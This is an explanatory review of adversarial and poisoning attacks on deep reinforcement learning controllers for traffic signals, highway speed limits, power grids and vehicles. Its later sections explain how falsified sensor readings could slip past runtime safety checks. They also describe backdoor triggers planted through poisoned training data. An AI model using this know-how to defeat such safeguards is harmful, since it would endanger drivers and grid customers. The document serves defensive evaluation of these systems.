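# Adversarial Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Power Grids, Traffic Control and Autonomous Vehicles

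## What learned controllers are and how false inputs mislead them

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in readings from a system and outputs an action. The training program scores the result with a reward, then adjusts the weights to make actions with good results more likely. Networks trained this way have beaten champion human players at Go and the video game Dota 2. Researchers have also proposed them as controllers for power grids, traffic signals and self-driving vehicles.

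A small, deliberate falsification of the readings these networks receive, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a well-trained controller choose a bad action. It is often claimed that this weakness rules DRL out of critical systems. To judge how far that is true, anyone who has to approve such a controller needs some understanding of how it works.

### One traffic signal

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained a DRL controller for a simulated copy of a real four-way junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. These 16 numbers are the observation. The controller then selects an action, which here is one of eight signal phases. A phase is a set of green lights for traffic streams that do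 not conflict. If the phase changes, the signal is yellow for three of the ten seconds. The rule that turns the observation into an action is called the policy, and here it is a small neural network with two inner layers of 64 units each.

The reward for each interval is the drop in waiting time plus the drop in queue length. Because these have different units, Saleh and colleagues divide the drop in waiting time by 200 seconds and the drop in queue length by 40 vehicles before adding them. If the total wait at the heads of the queues falls by 50 seconds and the queues shorten by 4 vehicles, the reward is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. When traffic backs up, the reward is negative.

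A policy that maximized only the next reward could do badly, since clearing one queue now may block another street a few minutes later. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.99 at the Cologne junction, so a reward eleven and a half minutes away counts about half as much as an immediate one. During training, the controller made 100,000 choices over nearly twelve days of simulated traffic. Its weights then stayed fixed.

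Many DRL controllers choose actions using Q-values. A Q-value estimates the discounted return from taking a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. *CROSS* (2026), a DRL system for signals across many junctions, defines the reward as minus the total length of the queues. Suppose that a green light for the north–south road would leave 10 vehicles queued after the next interval, with an expected return of −300 from then on, while a green for the east–west road would leave 14 vehicles, with an expected return of −310. With γ at 0.99, the two Q-values are −10 + 0.99 × (−300) = −307 and −14 + 0.99 × (−310) ≈ −321. The policy chooses the action with the higher Q-value, so north–south gets the green. During training, a program compares each estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap.

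The Cologne controller uses a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has no Q-values and trains the network to output a preference for each phase directly. In operation, both controllers score every possible action and take the one with the highest score, so anyone who can raise a wrong action's score above the right one's can change what the lights do.

Attackers mislead the controller through its observations. At the Cologne junction, vehicles send readings to the roadside by radio. A false report changes the numbers that the policy receives but not the actual queue of cars.

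### What such a controller would decide, and why engineers want one

A DRL controller at a junction decides which streams of traffic get a green light and for how long. In a power grid, it might decide which lines to switch, how much power a generator should supply, or when a battery should charge. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes policies for cars that use data from cameras and lidar (ranging by laser) to plan a path and avoid moving obstacles.

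Learned controllers are attractive because nobody has to write down a full model of the system first. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) argues that a traffic signal policy can learn from observed traffic, with no assumptions about how vehicles flow or whether demand stays steady. Fixed timing plans adapt poorly when traffic changes quickly, and so do actuated signals, which respond to detectors by preset rules. A learned controller also does not have to go through its phases in a set order, and the one in *CROSS* can skip phases that the traffic does not need.

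No engineer wrote the rule a learned controller follows, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to readings unlike those in its training.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an observation that someone has deliberately altered, within a limit called the attacker's budget, to make the policy act badly. The idea comes from image recognition, where Szegedy and others found that networks misclassify pictures that look the same to people as ones they classify correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this happens because many tiny changes to the input, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

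Take a policy that prefers the right action to the wrong one by a margin of 0.2. It reads 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.2, so an error in one input moves the score by a fifth of the error's size. The budget allows each input to be off by at most 0.02. An attacker who shifts every input by the full amount, always in the direction that favours the wrong action, moves the score by

100 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4.

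The margin goes from 0.2 in favour of the right action to 0.2 against it, so the controller chooses the wrong action. Errors of just over 0.01 per input would have been enough to change its choice.

If errors of the same size instead arise by chance, each drawn independently and uniformly from the range −0.02 to 0.02, some raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115, which becomes about 0.0023 in the score after multiplying by the weight of 0.2. The combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so for 100 inputs it is ten times as large, about 0.023. The margin of 0.2 is more than eight times that. An engineer could run a billion trials with random noise and almost certainly see no failure, even though the policy would fail at the first deliberate attack.

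Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar when they tried noise as a remedy. A network that recognized handwritten digits got 89.4% of adversarial inputs wrong. When they trained networks on images with random noise added, the error rates were 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The budget was large, a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read digits altered that much.

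An attacker generally needs larger errors to mislead a policy with fewer inputs. If the imagined policy had only 16 inputs, as at the Cologne junction, coordinated errors of 0.02 would move the score by 0.064, too little to change the decision. The attacker would need more than 0.0625 per input, which at that junction means 2.5 phantom vehicles in every queue and an error of 12.5 seconds in every waiting time. Real weights are uneven, and smaller errors may mislead a policy that depends heavily on one reading. Still, the invisible alterations used against image recognition are a poor guide to attacks on a controller with few sensors, where the attacker may have to make changes that an operator could notice.

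A trained network is also not a simple weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict the linear explanation for deep networks. The linear rule a network follows changes many times along the direction from a normal image to an adversarial one, and more often than along a random direction. The arithmetic above therefore shows how small errors can combine, but not how much error a particular network will tolerate.

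This objection doesn't remove the gap between random and deliberate errors, which experiments have measured in DRL policies. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained a policy to play the video game Pong from screen images of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on its score, but noise of 0.05 damaged it severely. Adversarial inputs succeeded at 0.001, a twentieth of the random noise that had little effect. When Kos and Song plotted the actions the policy chose for small changes around a single frame, the plot was broken into many small regions, which fits the non-linear picture better than the linear one.

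### The first demonstrations, on games

The Pong result was one of several in early 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three training algorithms to train policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then altered the images the trained policies received. Each policy's input was the last four screens at 84 by 84 pixels, more than 28,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each value by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more. In one Pong sequence, the policy was about to play a good shot, but the altered image made it miss the ball. Deep Q-networks, which act on Q-values, were the most susceptible, but no algorithm produced a policy that withstood the changes.

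The attacker did not need access to the policy under attack. Huang and colleagues computed alterations using a separately trained policy for the same game, and these also lowered the target policy's score. They lowered it less than alterations computed on the target itself, and less still when the two policies were trained with different algorithms, but the loss remained significant for most games.

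It is unclear how much this matters for physical equipment. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, so the altered pictures are indistinguishable from the originals in that format. This makes the attack hard to spot. It is also hard to carry out, because nobody could produce such a small change by painting or lighting an object in front of a normal camera. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after the camera had captured the image. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they did not test this.

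Huang and colleagues described their work as the first on adversarial inputs against a policy in operation, but *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had reported related results a few weeks earlier. Behzadan and Munir sampled a Q-network at intervals while it learned Pong and altered 100 of its observations each time. One of their two methods changed the network's preferred action in every case, and more than 70% of the alterations also worked on a second network. They also fed false observations to a policy during its training, and it kept losing. Huang and colleagues instead measured how much such inputs worsened a fully trained policy's play.

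### The claim that vulnerability "precludes" use

In 2020, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues surveyed the published attacks and defences in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. According to its abstract, deep reinforcement learning's susceptibility to attack "precludes its use in real-life critical systems and applications", such as smart grids, traffic control and autonomous vehicles, "unless its vulnerabilities are addressed and mitigated".

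In their introduction, however, Ilahi and colleagues cite the "rapid adoption" of DRL in critical real-world applications as the reason its security matters. This conflicts with a literal reading of their claim that DRL's weakness "precludes" its use, because such a weakness should have prevented the adoption. The two statements are consistent only if "precludes" means that such controllers ought to stay out of service until someone has dealt with the weakness. That is a recommendation, and supporting it would require knowing how an attacker could reach the controller and how much harm would follow.

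Ilahi and colleagues offer little evidence for either statement. They support the claim of rapid adoption with a survey of research on autonomous driving and a paper on financial trading. In their list of applications, they cite a 2016 workshop paper about microgrids (small local power networks) for smart grids, and two works for driverless vehicles, one of which is a computer-graphics paper on locomotion skills.

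The survey reviews experiments, and its body contains no attack on a controller in service and no case of a grid operator, road authority or car maker rejecting a DRL controller because of this vulnerability. A summary table lists 28 attack studies. Twelve include Pong, and most of the others use different games, simulated robots or path-finding tasks. No study in the table attacks a power grid controller or a traffic signal. The closest to the three sectors are a car-racing simulator, a model-car task and the energy management of an electric vehicle. In the last of these, false inputs made the controller waste fuel or run the battery flat before the end of the trip.

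The survey gives good reason for caution. Attackers degraded policies in a wide range of simulated tasks, and most defences worked only against the type of attack they were designed for. But the survey does not show whether vulnerability is what has kept DRL out of the critical systems that don't use it. Ilahi and colleagues also name other obstacles, including the amount of experience that training requires and the difficulty of explaining a policy's choices. They suggest that DRL may become fit for critical applications only once better methods of explanation exist.

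Claims that DRL was being widely adopted predate 2020. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, described a "rampant adoption" of DRL in commercial and critical systems, though the deployed uses they named were in robotics and portfolio management. Wu and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, calling for systematic study of the vulnerabilities before DRL spreads widely through industrial and safety-critical settings. This is reasonable whether or not the vulnerabilities have prevented any deployments so far.

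## Where such controllers already run and what has kept others out

DRL already runs in at least one critical system despite its vulnerability to false inputs. On 8 March 2024, Tennessee's road authority let a DRL policy take over the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, a highway that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day.

Two weaker versions of the claim could still hold. Authorities might accept learned policies but limit what they control because of the vulnerability. Or the vulnerability might be one of several obstacles, and not necessarily the biggest. Choosing between these versions requires knowing what deployed policies decide, what can overrule them, and what engineers say has held other controllers back.

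### Speed limits on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Nashville system. Signs on 67 gantries, about half a mile apart, show drivers a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The policy picks a limit for each gantry every 30 seconds, day and night, to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months and was still running when the paper was written.

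For each gantry, the policy uses only five numbers. A roadside radar sensor provides two of them, the average speed of the traffic and the occupancy, which is the share of time that vehicles spend in front of the sensor. Two more are the same readings for the next gantry upstream, and the fifth is the speed limit for the next gantry downstream.

The radar readings are averages over 90 seconds, which reduces sensor noise and would also limit the effect of a brief falsification. The sensors report every 30 seconds, so if the three reports in each average count equally and traffic is moving at 60 mph, a single false report of 0 mph would lower the average only to 40 mph. An attacker who falsified every report for 90 seconds would control the whole average.

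Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries and a busy on-ramp. The reward penalized high speed limits in congestion, and favoured lowering limits gradually towards a queue and keeping them high on a clear road. The team then ran the policy on live sensor readings without displaying its choices, adjusted the software until it behaved acceptably, and only then connected it to the signs. Each new version undergoes about a month of testing on live data.

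*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same system, compared ten samples of real readings with ten of simulated readings. The real samples differed more from the simulated ones than from one another. The team calls the policy robust to this mismatch because it kept producing speed limits that rarely needed correction. But the mismatch came from ordinary traffic, and nobody had chosen the readings to mislead the policy.

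### The checks on its decisions

Several programs separate from the policy act as runtime safeguards and can restrict or replace its choice of speed limit before it reaches the sign. One rules out any limit more than 10 mph above the limit at the next gantry downstream, following the US standard for traffic signs. Drivers approaching a queue therefore see limits of 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph rather than a sudden drop.

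A speed-matching check corrects limits that don't fit the traffic. When the policy picks 30 mph, the program substitutes the measured speed, rounded up to a multiple of ten, as far as the 10 mph rule allows. It makes a similar correction when the policy picks 70 mph on a crowded road. Another check caps the limit at the local maximum, which staff at the traffic management centre can change for roadworks or special events. Finally, the program lowers any single high limit between two lower ones. The centre's software verifies the result before posting it.

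Counting every gantry, the policy's choice reached the sign uncorrected 81.3% of the time westbound and 87.4% eastbound. Most corrections occurred at gantries with a maximum below 70 mph. The policy had trained with the same maximum everywhere, so it kept choosing 70 there when the road was clear. Without those gantries, Zhang and colleagues report higher figures:

| Direction and time | Policy's choice posted | Corrected to match traffic speed | Corrected to remove an isolated high limit |
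|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, rush hour | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The abstract's claim that the policy operates "up to 98% of the time" matches the all-day westbound average, which leaves out the gantries with a lower maximum. In the eastbound rush hour, when the signs matter most, the checks changed more than one decision in eight. These figures understate how much the checks do, because they count the policy's choice only after the 10 mph rule has removed some of its options.

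Zhang and colleagues designed the checks to enforce road rules. They do not discuss adversarial inputs in their 2025 report, and in the 2024 report the word "adversarial" appears only in a summary of other research on training methods.

The checks would still restrict an attacker, but how much would depend on which reading was falsified. If traffic were flowing at 65 mph and a false occupancy reading led the policy to choose a limit of 30, the speed-matching check would round 65 up to 70 and restore that limit, provided the next gantry downstream showed at least 60. But if the speed reading falsely showed 25 mph, the check would round it up to 30 and leave the error in place, because it uses the same reading as the policy. The 10 mph rule would then hold the next three gantries upstream to at most 40, 50 and 60, so one false sensor could lower the limits along about two miles of clear road.

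A falsely high speed reading could instead hide a queue and leave the sign at 70. Drivers would lose the warning but could still see the road ahead, and the policy can't brake a car or close a lane.

### What the speed limits achieved

A program with fixed rules set the speed limits before the learned policy replaced it. Zhang and colleagues ran the latest version of that program in the background for 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and compared it with the policy, using a dense network of cameras along four miles of the highway. When a driver was about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the policy had posted a 30 mph limit at the preceding gantry 88.6% of the time, while the fixed rules would have done so 74.4% of the time. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. The policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, taking under a minute on average compared with 2.15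 minutes for the fixed rules.

When Zhang and colleagues scored the policy with its own radar data instead of the cameras, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%, because many of the missed warnings did not show up in the coarser data. The problem would be worse in a test with false inputs, since the evaluator would be judging the controller with data that contained errors the attacker had introduced.

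The crash figures are less conclusive than the 26% fall in the crash rate reported in the abstract suggests. The 26% appears to be the difference between two changes. Where and when the system lowered the speed limit, or would have lowered it had it been running, monthly crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8. At other times they rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. Total crashes went from 42.0 a month to 42.3, while traffic on the road grew by 6.6%.

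Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier incident, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the "after" year began in June 2023, more than eight months before the learned policy took over, so the old rules were still in use for most of that year. These preliminary figures may support variable speed limits in general, but they cannot show that a learned policy prevents more crashes than fixed rules.

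### One hundred cars on the same highway

In November 2022, researchers ran 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up. Zhang and colleagues describe the vehicles' controllers as based on reinforcement learning. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called the test the largest traffic experiment with autonomous vehicles on an open highway up to that time.

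*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller designed for this highway. Its policy takes as input the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front, the gap between them, and estimates of suitable speeds up to a kilometre ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

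A failsafe can overrule the policy and brake as hard as the controller's limits allow. It does so when the estimated time to a collision drops to six seconds. To leave a margin, it exaggerates the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead:

closing speed = (1 + 4/30) × own speed + 1 − speed of the vehicle in front

If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the formula gives 34 + 1 − 30 = 5. The failsafe therefore brakes whenever the gap is 6 × 5 = 30 metres or less.

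Like the speed-matching check on the highway signs, this failsafe depends on readings that the policy also uses. If the measured speed of the vehicle in front were 1 metre per second too high, the failsafe would brake at a gap of 24 metres instead of 30. If it were 5 metres per second too high, the calculated closing speed would be zero, and the failsafe, the one component meant to catch a bad decision by the policy, would not brake at any gap. That is a large error, a sixth of the true speed.

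The estimates for the road ahead use a commercial data feed with a delay of about three minutes. Lichtlé and colleagues found in simulation that the controller was robust to losing this information, but that does not show how it would respond to false values from the feed.

The reported fuel savings of more than 15%, with one car in 25 using the controller on journeys with many stop-and-go waves, come from simulation and not from the 100-vehicle trial. The trial shows that researchers could put learned controllers on a public highway, but a temporary experiment is weaker evidence of what an authority would approve than a speed limit system in daily service.

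### Voltage control in Jiangsu

There is less evidence of live control in power grids. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. It exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run the grid. The policy took under 20 milliseconds to calculate how to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses on the transmission lines.

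It is unclear whether the prototype acted on the grid or only advised its operators. The abstract calls it "deployed", but attributes the results to numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which suggests calculation rather than live control.

An earlier design for a similar controller also suggests that the Jiangsu prototype advised operators rather than controlling the grid itself. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) presented a system in which the policy suggests an action and its expected effect, and a supervisor verifies the suggestion before anyone carries it out. They expected the software to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of automatic grid operation only in the long term. Their slides describe a plan and do not document the Jiangsu installation, so they can't settle how the prototype was used. Counting it as a precedent for autonomous control would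 be unwise without a record of actions it carried out on the grid.

If the prototype only advised, an operator decided whether to act on its suggestions. The protection this gave against false inputs would depend on whether the operator had another way to check the readings. An operator who saw the same false voltages as the policy might well approve its suggestion.

Other Chinese projects tested policies on data from real grids. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) used planning cases from Zhejiang province. The aim was to reduce engineers' work in preparing future operating scenarios, a stage when there is still time to catch mistakes.

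*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid to test policies that adjust the output of power plants. Three of the policies solved every frequency problem in the tests but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases. These overloads would give an operator reason to hesitate over such a controller even if nobody could falsify its inputs.

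### Obstacles that operators and researchers name

Grid operators worry that the model used to train a policy will not match their network. Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined this concern with ISO New England, which runs the region's transmission grid, in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024). They trained policies on models with wrong values for the lines' impedance (opposition to current), then tested them on accurate models. On a test grid with 200 buses (connection points), the policies corrected voltages near-optimally even with errors of up to 20% on every line. The errors had more effect on how well the policies reduced power losses.

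Operators also asked what would happen when a line failed and changed the network's topology, the pattern of its connections. Shi and colleagues trained a policy on 20 selected outages in a model of the New England grid with about 1,200 buses, then tested it on ten outages not used in training. In 5,000 test scenarios, it corrected the voltages in a single step every time.

Operators also want to adjust as little equipment as possible, to limit wear and effort. One policy moved all 17 adjustable transformers in a test grid in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. It stopped doing so when Shi and colleagues added a large enough reward for leaving equipment alone.

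Shi and colleagues conclude that such policies are suitable for managing real grids. That goes further than their evidence, which all comes from simulation. They also do not discuss adversarial inputs. Their tests put errors in the model during training, while an attacker would falsify readings during operation and choose the most harmful errors.

Some obstacles to deployment are unrelated to learning. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) reports a field trial at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The method repeatedly calculates the best signal timings from a mathematical model of the traffic and uses no learned policy. The obstacles listed in the paper are missing or poor sensor data, unreliable computing and communications, coordination with local authorities, and the need for a fail-safe. The cameras had a good view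 only of the area near each junction. Where the data were inadequate, the team assumed a constant level of congestion based on past observations.

The trial lasted two hours a day for four days in June 2021. The algorithm could change only how the green time was divided, and a program checked each new timing before sending it to the signals. City engineers watched through cameras, and the old timings resumed after each session.

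Wang and colleagues note that only a few real-time signal control methods are widely used outside simulation. If practical problems hold back even methods without a neural network, adversarial inputs cannot be the only reason that DRL-controlled traffic signals are rare.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) lists several obstacles to using learned traffic signals. The first is a lack of testing under varied demand, as many researchers train and test a policy on the same traffic. Many also simplify the signal phases, or compare the policy only with fixed timings and not with the actuated signals that most engineers would otherwise use. The list also includes slow training in detailed simulators, but it does not mention deliberate attacks.

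Kwesiga and colleagues' policy reduced average delays by 11 to 32% compared with optimized actuated signals, depending on the traffic movement. A policy trained on one pattern of journeys coped with similar patterns but did worse when the pattern changed substantially. Training on a range of patterns made the policy much more reliable. These results come from one hypothetical junction in a simulator, with no right turns and no calibration against real drivers. The policy also assumes accurate vehicle counts for every lane, from cameras or from the vehicles themselves, and the attack at the Cologne junction used false reports from vehicles.

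An operator may also find that a simpler method works just as well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, collected 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from early 2020 and set aside 1,000 for testing. They trained one policy by DRL and another by imitation learning. For the imitation policy, they tried random actions in a simulator, kept about 20,000 that solved the problem, and trained a network to reproduce them. The DRL policy failed on 22 of the 1,000 test cases when it always took its preferred action, and the imitation policy failed on 21.

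A difference of one case is too small to show which policy is better, but imitation learning took less training and needed no reward, which had been difficult to design. With one type of reward, training failed without a bonus for success and became fast with a large one.

This weakens the case for using DRL on that task but does not address false inputs. Both policies used the same network architecture, and small coordinated errors can add up across many inputs however a network was trained. A full description of the Jiangsu grid's state contained 1,442 numbers, compared with the five that the policy reads at each Nashville gantry.

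### Which version of the claim fits

The Nashville speed limits show that vulnerability does not strictly prevent use, but they do not show that the policy would withstand an attack. A controller can run for years without anyone trying to deceive it, and neither report on the system describes a test with deliberately falsified readings.

Engineers have limited the authority of these controllers, but they don't cite adversarial inputs as a reason. Zhang and colleagues restricted their policy so that the signs would follow road rules and make sense to drivers. Lichtlé and colleagues added their failsafe to prevent collisions, and Shi and Wang proposed a supervisor as a step toward automatic operation.

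The best-supported explanation is that DRL faces several obstacles, but the published record does not show how much adversarial vulnerability contributes. Operators and field researchers describe problems with models, sensors, communications, demand and proof of benefit. Warnings about adversarial inputs come mainly from researchers who study attacks, such as Ilahi and colleagues. Practitioners may have judged the danger small or never examined it. The record is also small and probably uneven, since a utility that rejects a controller has little reason to publish why.

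## Defining the attacker and finding the worst case

The results of testing a controller with false inputs depend on two choices the tester makes beforehand, namely what the attacker can do and how hard to search for the most harmful attack within those limits. Poor choices can make a fragile controller look safe or a usable one look unusable.

### What the attacker can touch

Wu and colleagues list five targets for attacks on DRL: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who change the surroundings from attackers who tamper with sensors. For example, if someone puts a box in the road, the car's sensors report it correctly, whereas someone who alters the camera's output changes only what the policy receives.

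An attacker can change the surroundings without access to the controller. Demontis and colleagues describe a test in which a small printed sticker in view of a robot's camera could stop the robot from grasping objects. A driver could brake oddly near a self-driving car, or the owner of a large electrical load could switch it on and off. The readings in these cases would all be true, but they might be unlike anything in the policy's training. In games, opponents who behave strangely have beaten strong policies.

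False readings can also enter from outside the operator's own equipment. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on programs that forecast electricity demand using temperatures from a weather service. A temperature that is off by one degree can cause a large forecasting error. The utility may then start generators it doesn't need if the forecast is too high, or have to cut off some customers if it is too low. These programs are not DRL controllers, but a policy that used the forecast as an input would receive the error too. The paper also cites work in which false meter readings hid electricity theft from detection programs, where the attacker could be any customer with a meter at home.

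### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the policy's internal weights, and a black-box attacker does not. Demontis and colleagues consider it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of a system, but useful for finding out how badly a policy could perform.

A black-box attacker may still know a lot, such as the training method or the past week's readings and actions. With enough recorded readings and actions, the attacker can train a copy of the policy and compute an attack on the copy. The same attack may work on the original, just as Huang and colleagues' altered game images worked on policies other than the one they were computed for. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection.

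An attacker's knowledge can also be out of date. If the attacker learns the state of the system only after a few seconds, that state may already have changed. The delay could spoil an attack on a moving car, but it would matter little for a grid controller that acts every five minutes.

If the controller has a defence, the tester should assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A defence that stops older attacks may still fail against one tailored to it.

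### How much the attacker can change

Researchers usually let the attacker change every reading at every step by up to a fixed amount, written ε. This limit is easy to compute with but can be hard to interpret, because many tests apply it to readings that the software has rescaled. If a program divided voltage readings by a typical variation of 0.01, an ε of 0.15 would allow a voltage error of 0.0015 in the original units. An approving authority needs the limit in volts, vehicles or metres per second, so that engineers can compare it with what a faulty or compromised sensor could report.

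A budget can also limit how often the attacker acts. In a task with many steps, small errors can add up because each wrong action changes the situation the policy faces next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a difference from image recognition and adds that overly aggressive attacks can make a task impossible. If the attacker could replace every reading with any value, no controller that relied on those readings could do well, and a test would reveal nothing about the policy.

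### Why realizability changes the results

A realizable attack uses only changes that someone could make in the physical system or its communications. Small changes to every reading at once are often unrealizable, because few attackers control every sensor. But an attacker who does control a sensor has no reason to keep the change small.

In the earlier example of a policy with 100 inputs, an error of 0.02 in every input was enough to overturn a margin of 0.2. An attacker who could reach only five of those inputs, each with a weight of 0.2, would move the score by

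5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.02,

a tenth of the margin. But if the same attacker could make each of the five readings wrong by a little more than 0.2, the decision would change after all. A standard test can therefore overstate the number of readings at risk and understate the size of the errors.

A false reading must also look plausible if people or programs check it, as utilities do with programs that flag bad data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this requirement can lead to stronger attacks. In images from a driving simulator, changing each pixel by up to 15 brightness levels out of 255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians in place. They instead used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic street scene with the pedestrians and bicycles removed from the crossing. Another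 version of the attack produced a believable sequence in which the car had already passed the crossing.

These attacks cut the policies' rewards by more than half in various simulated environments and broke defences that had withstood noise. Sun and colleagues conclude that those defences had looked effective mainly because the earlier attacks could barely change what an image showed.

Their images are realistic, but the attack may still be impractical. Their attacker observes the true scene in real time, knows the policy and all its defences, and replaces each image before the policy receives it. This might be possible for someone who controls the camera feed, but not for someone who can only place a sticker at the roadside. A tester therefore has to check both whether a false input would look normal and whether anyone could produce it.

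### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data or simulator used to train the controller before it enters service. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning in power grids than on attacks during operation, because most researchers assume that training is secure. One exception they cite is a study of a DRL policy that set electricity prices, in which poisoning could stall the policy's learning, lose money or increase peak demand.

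The hardest kind of poisoning to detect leaves the policy behaving normally until a chosen signal appears. Demontis and colleagues describe a car that drives well except when it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Ordinary tests would probably not include the sticker, and a search for small harmful changes might not find it either. An authority would do better to ask where the training data, simulator and weights came from, and who could have altered them. If the operator retrains the policy on live readings, anyone who can falsify those readings could also poison the policy.

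### AI systems and access to networks

Many attacks on readings would require getting into the operator's network first, and AI systems have become better at this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models that AISI tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

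AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reported that no model had completed it. Soon afterwards, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.

These simulations begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, so they do not show that a model could break into a real utility from outside. They also do not test whether a model could work out which false readings would mislead a policy. The strongest models are not freely available. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, had weaker cyber skills than the leading closed models. But a grid controller may be in service for many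 years, and an authority should not assume that the skill to enter its network will stay rare for that long.

False readings add most to the danger when an attacker can tamper with sensors or messages but cannot send commands, as with the radio reports at the Cologne junction. An intruder who can already send commands to circuit breakers does not need to deceive a policy.

### True states and false observations

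After choosing an attacker, the tester looks for the worst that this attacker could do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, describes a system in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken.

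In the state-adversarial version, the system is in a true state s, and the attacker gives the policy a false state ŝ, chosen from the set B(s) of all observations that the budget allows in s. The policy π chooses the action π(ŝ), and the system then moves from the true state s to its next state s′. For example, falsifying a car's position doesn't move the car, but it changes how the policy steers and therefore where the car goes.

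If each action has a predictable result, the return that a fixed policy earns under the worst possible attack satisfies

V(s) = the lowest value, over every ŝ in B(s), of r + γV(s′).

Here r is the reward for taking action π(ŝ) in the true state s, and γ is the discount factor. The first term measures the immediate damage, and the second measures the damage that becomes possible later.

### A voltage controller that acts too late

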